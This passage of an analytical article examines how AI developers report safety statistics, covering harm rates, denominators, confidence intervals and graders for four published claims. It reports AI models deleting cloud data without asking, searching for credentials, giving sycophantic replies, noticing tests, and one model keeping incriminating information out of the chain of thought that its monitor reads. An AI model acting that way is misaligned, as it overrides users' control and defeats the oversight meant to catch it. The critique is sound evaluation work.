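| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.81 | Yes |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.19 | 1.77 to 2.71 | Yes |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 2.55 | 1.99 to 3.26 | Yes |

For self-harm, the rates correspond to about 35 and 26 replies, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 4 million turns per model. For hate, the counts are about 125 and 273, which is far too uneven to be chance. But the two samples come from different weeks, so the counts don't show that the newer model caused the rise.

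The denominators are an assumption. Williams and colleagues list about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each older model. They report a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremism under GPT-5, but a single case in 200,000 turns would be 0.5 per 100,000.

GPT-5.2's published rates also suggest a larger denominator. They appear twice, once as raw frequencies and once as baselines for the statistical tests, with half a case added to each count in the baselines. Across the nine categories in both lists, the baseline is 0.1 higher in five and the same in four. With 200,000 turns, half a case would have added 0.25 to every rate. If the two lists use the same data, GPT-5.2's rates came from more than 500,000 turns.

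This doesn't settle the exact number, but every verdict in the table would stay the same even if GPT-5.2's rates came from only 200,000 turns.

The denominator matters more for the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues report that extremism rose 17.9-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns. With 700,000 turns for each model, that would be one case for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5.1. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the exact confidence interval for the increase would run from twofold to nearly 600-fold.

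### Four published claims

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Google's *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 company post about the AI-written summaries in its search results, reports policy violations on less than one in 7 million unique queries. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work.

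| Claim | Design | Denominator | Grader | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive conversations, 2025 | Apparently before and after an update | Production replies, number not given | OpenAI's own detection system | None |
| Sycophancy, 2025 | Randomised experiment | Random sample of replies, size not given | Sycophancy score, error rates not given | None |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Monitoring after launch | Unique queries that showed an overview | Not described | None |
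| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Both models continue the same tasks | 54,218 internal coding tasks | A model that reads the chain of thought | Readers can calculate one |

**Sensitive conversations.** The reductions are 65% for mental health and self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. All compare recent traffic with the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. For self-harm, OpenAI had added other safeguards as well as the new model, so the reduction isn't the effect of the model alone.

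About 25 undesired replies before the update and 9 after it are enough to detect a 65% reduction, but the interval around that estimate would run from about 23% to 83%. With ten times as many undesired replies, it would run from about 55% to 72%. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which interval is closer to the truth.

OpenAI also measured the improvement in two other ways. The table shows the reduction in undesired replies measured by each method. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

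| Area | Production, against August's GPT-5 | Difficult prompts, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The columns use different baselines and different conversations, so their results need not match. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, and that much disagreement tends to make two models look more alike than they are.

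OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false positives in order to catch enough unsafe conversations. If false alarms continued at the same rate after the update, they could have made up at most 35% of the earlier flags, because the flagged rate reportedly fell by 65%. But part of that fall could have come from the new model's wording setting off fewer false alarms.

Williams and colleagues found 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 turns under GPT-5 Thinking and 5.5 under GPT-5.1 Thinking. These rates can't confirm the fall, because the October update was to ChatGPT's default model. The two measurements also define failure differently, since a reply can fall short of OpenAI's desired behaviour without giving unsafe help.

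**Sycophancy.** The test behind this claim has the best design of the four, because it randomly assigned users to arms that ran at the same time, and the grader read a random sample of replies instead of relying on ratings. OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary. If 5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, about 430 replies per arm would have been enough to detect a 69% fall, so the improvement over GPT-4o is easy to believe. In a separate test on fixed prompts, the score fell by a similar 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

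The gap between free and paying users is much less certain. At the same 5% rate, telling a 69% fall from a 75% fall would take about 31,000 replies in each arm of each group.

A bigger concern is that OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used to measure the result, some of the fall could come from the model learning to avoid what that grader marks as sycophantic. Human labels on a few hundred replies from each arm would help test this.

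**AI Overviews.** Google's rate is 0.014 per 100,000, about 350 times lower than the rate of harm in the running example. It is based on unique queries, so it doesn't account for how many people saw each overview. If a million people typed the same query and got a bad overview, and 7 million other queries were typed once each and got good ones, one in eight of the overviews people saw would be bad.

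Google gives the figure after describing how it monitors feedback and external reports. If it found the violations that way, the rate includes only those that somebody noticed. If about 0.6% of harmful replies lead to a complaint, as in the invented reporting chain used earlier, the true rate would be about 1 in 42,000. Establishing the published limit from a random sample would take a grader with almost no false positives and about 21 million unique queries without a violation.

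The claim about GPT-6 Astra is the easiest to check because OpenAI published the counts. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above, which covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Treating the two sets as independent gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction. Both models continued the same tasks, so the evidence of a difference is at least as strong as this interval suggests.

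The grader is the weaker part. It judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the two models misbehaved equally often and the grader caught 90% of Sol's cases, the observed counts would mean it caught only 42% of Astra's. That would be a very large loss of sensitivity, but a smaller loss could explain part of the reduction. People could check all 107 flags within a few days, though this wouldn't reveal the cases the grader missed.

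Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding every task in which either model did so still leaves a reduction of about 57%, so openly expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain the result. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so not every behaviour improved. OpenAI treats the simulation as evidence about its internal use of the model, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

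### What a credible report states

- The written definition of the harm, with its severity levels and any change since the previous report.
- The unit of the denominator (turns, conversations, users or queries), the period, and the traffic left out.
- The number of harmful cases and the total for each version, not only a percentage reduction.
- How users or conversations came to get each version, whether the versions ran at the same time, and what else changed.
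- How the developer chose which turns to label, with the weights and the effective sample size if the choice wasn't random.
- The grader and its version, its sensitivity and false-positive rate for each arm, whether training used the same grader, and how many flags people confirmed.
- An interval for the difference between versions that allows for repeated turns from the same user and for uncertainty about the grader.
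- The main outcome, margins and stopping rule that the developer set in advance, with the results for every category tested, including those that got worse.
- The change in refusals of harmless requests over the same period.
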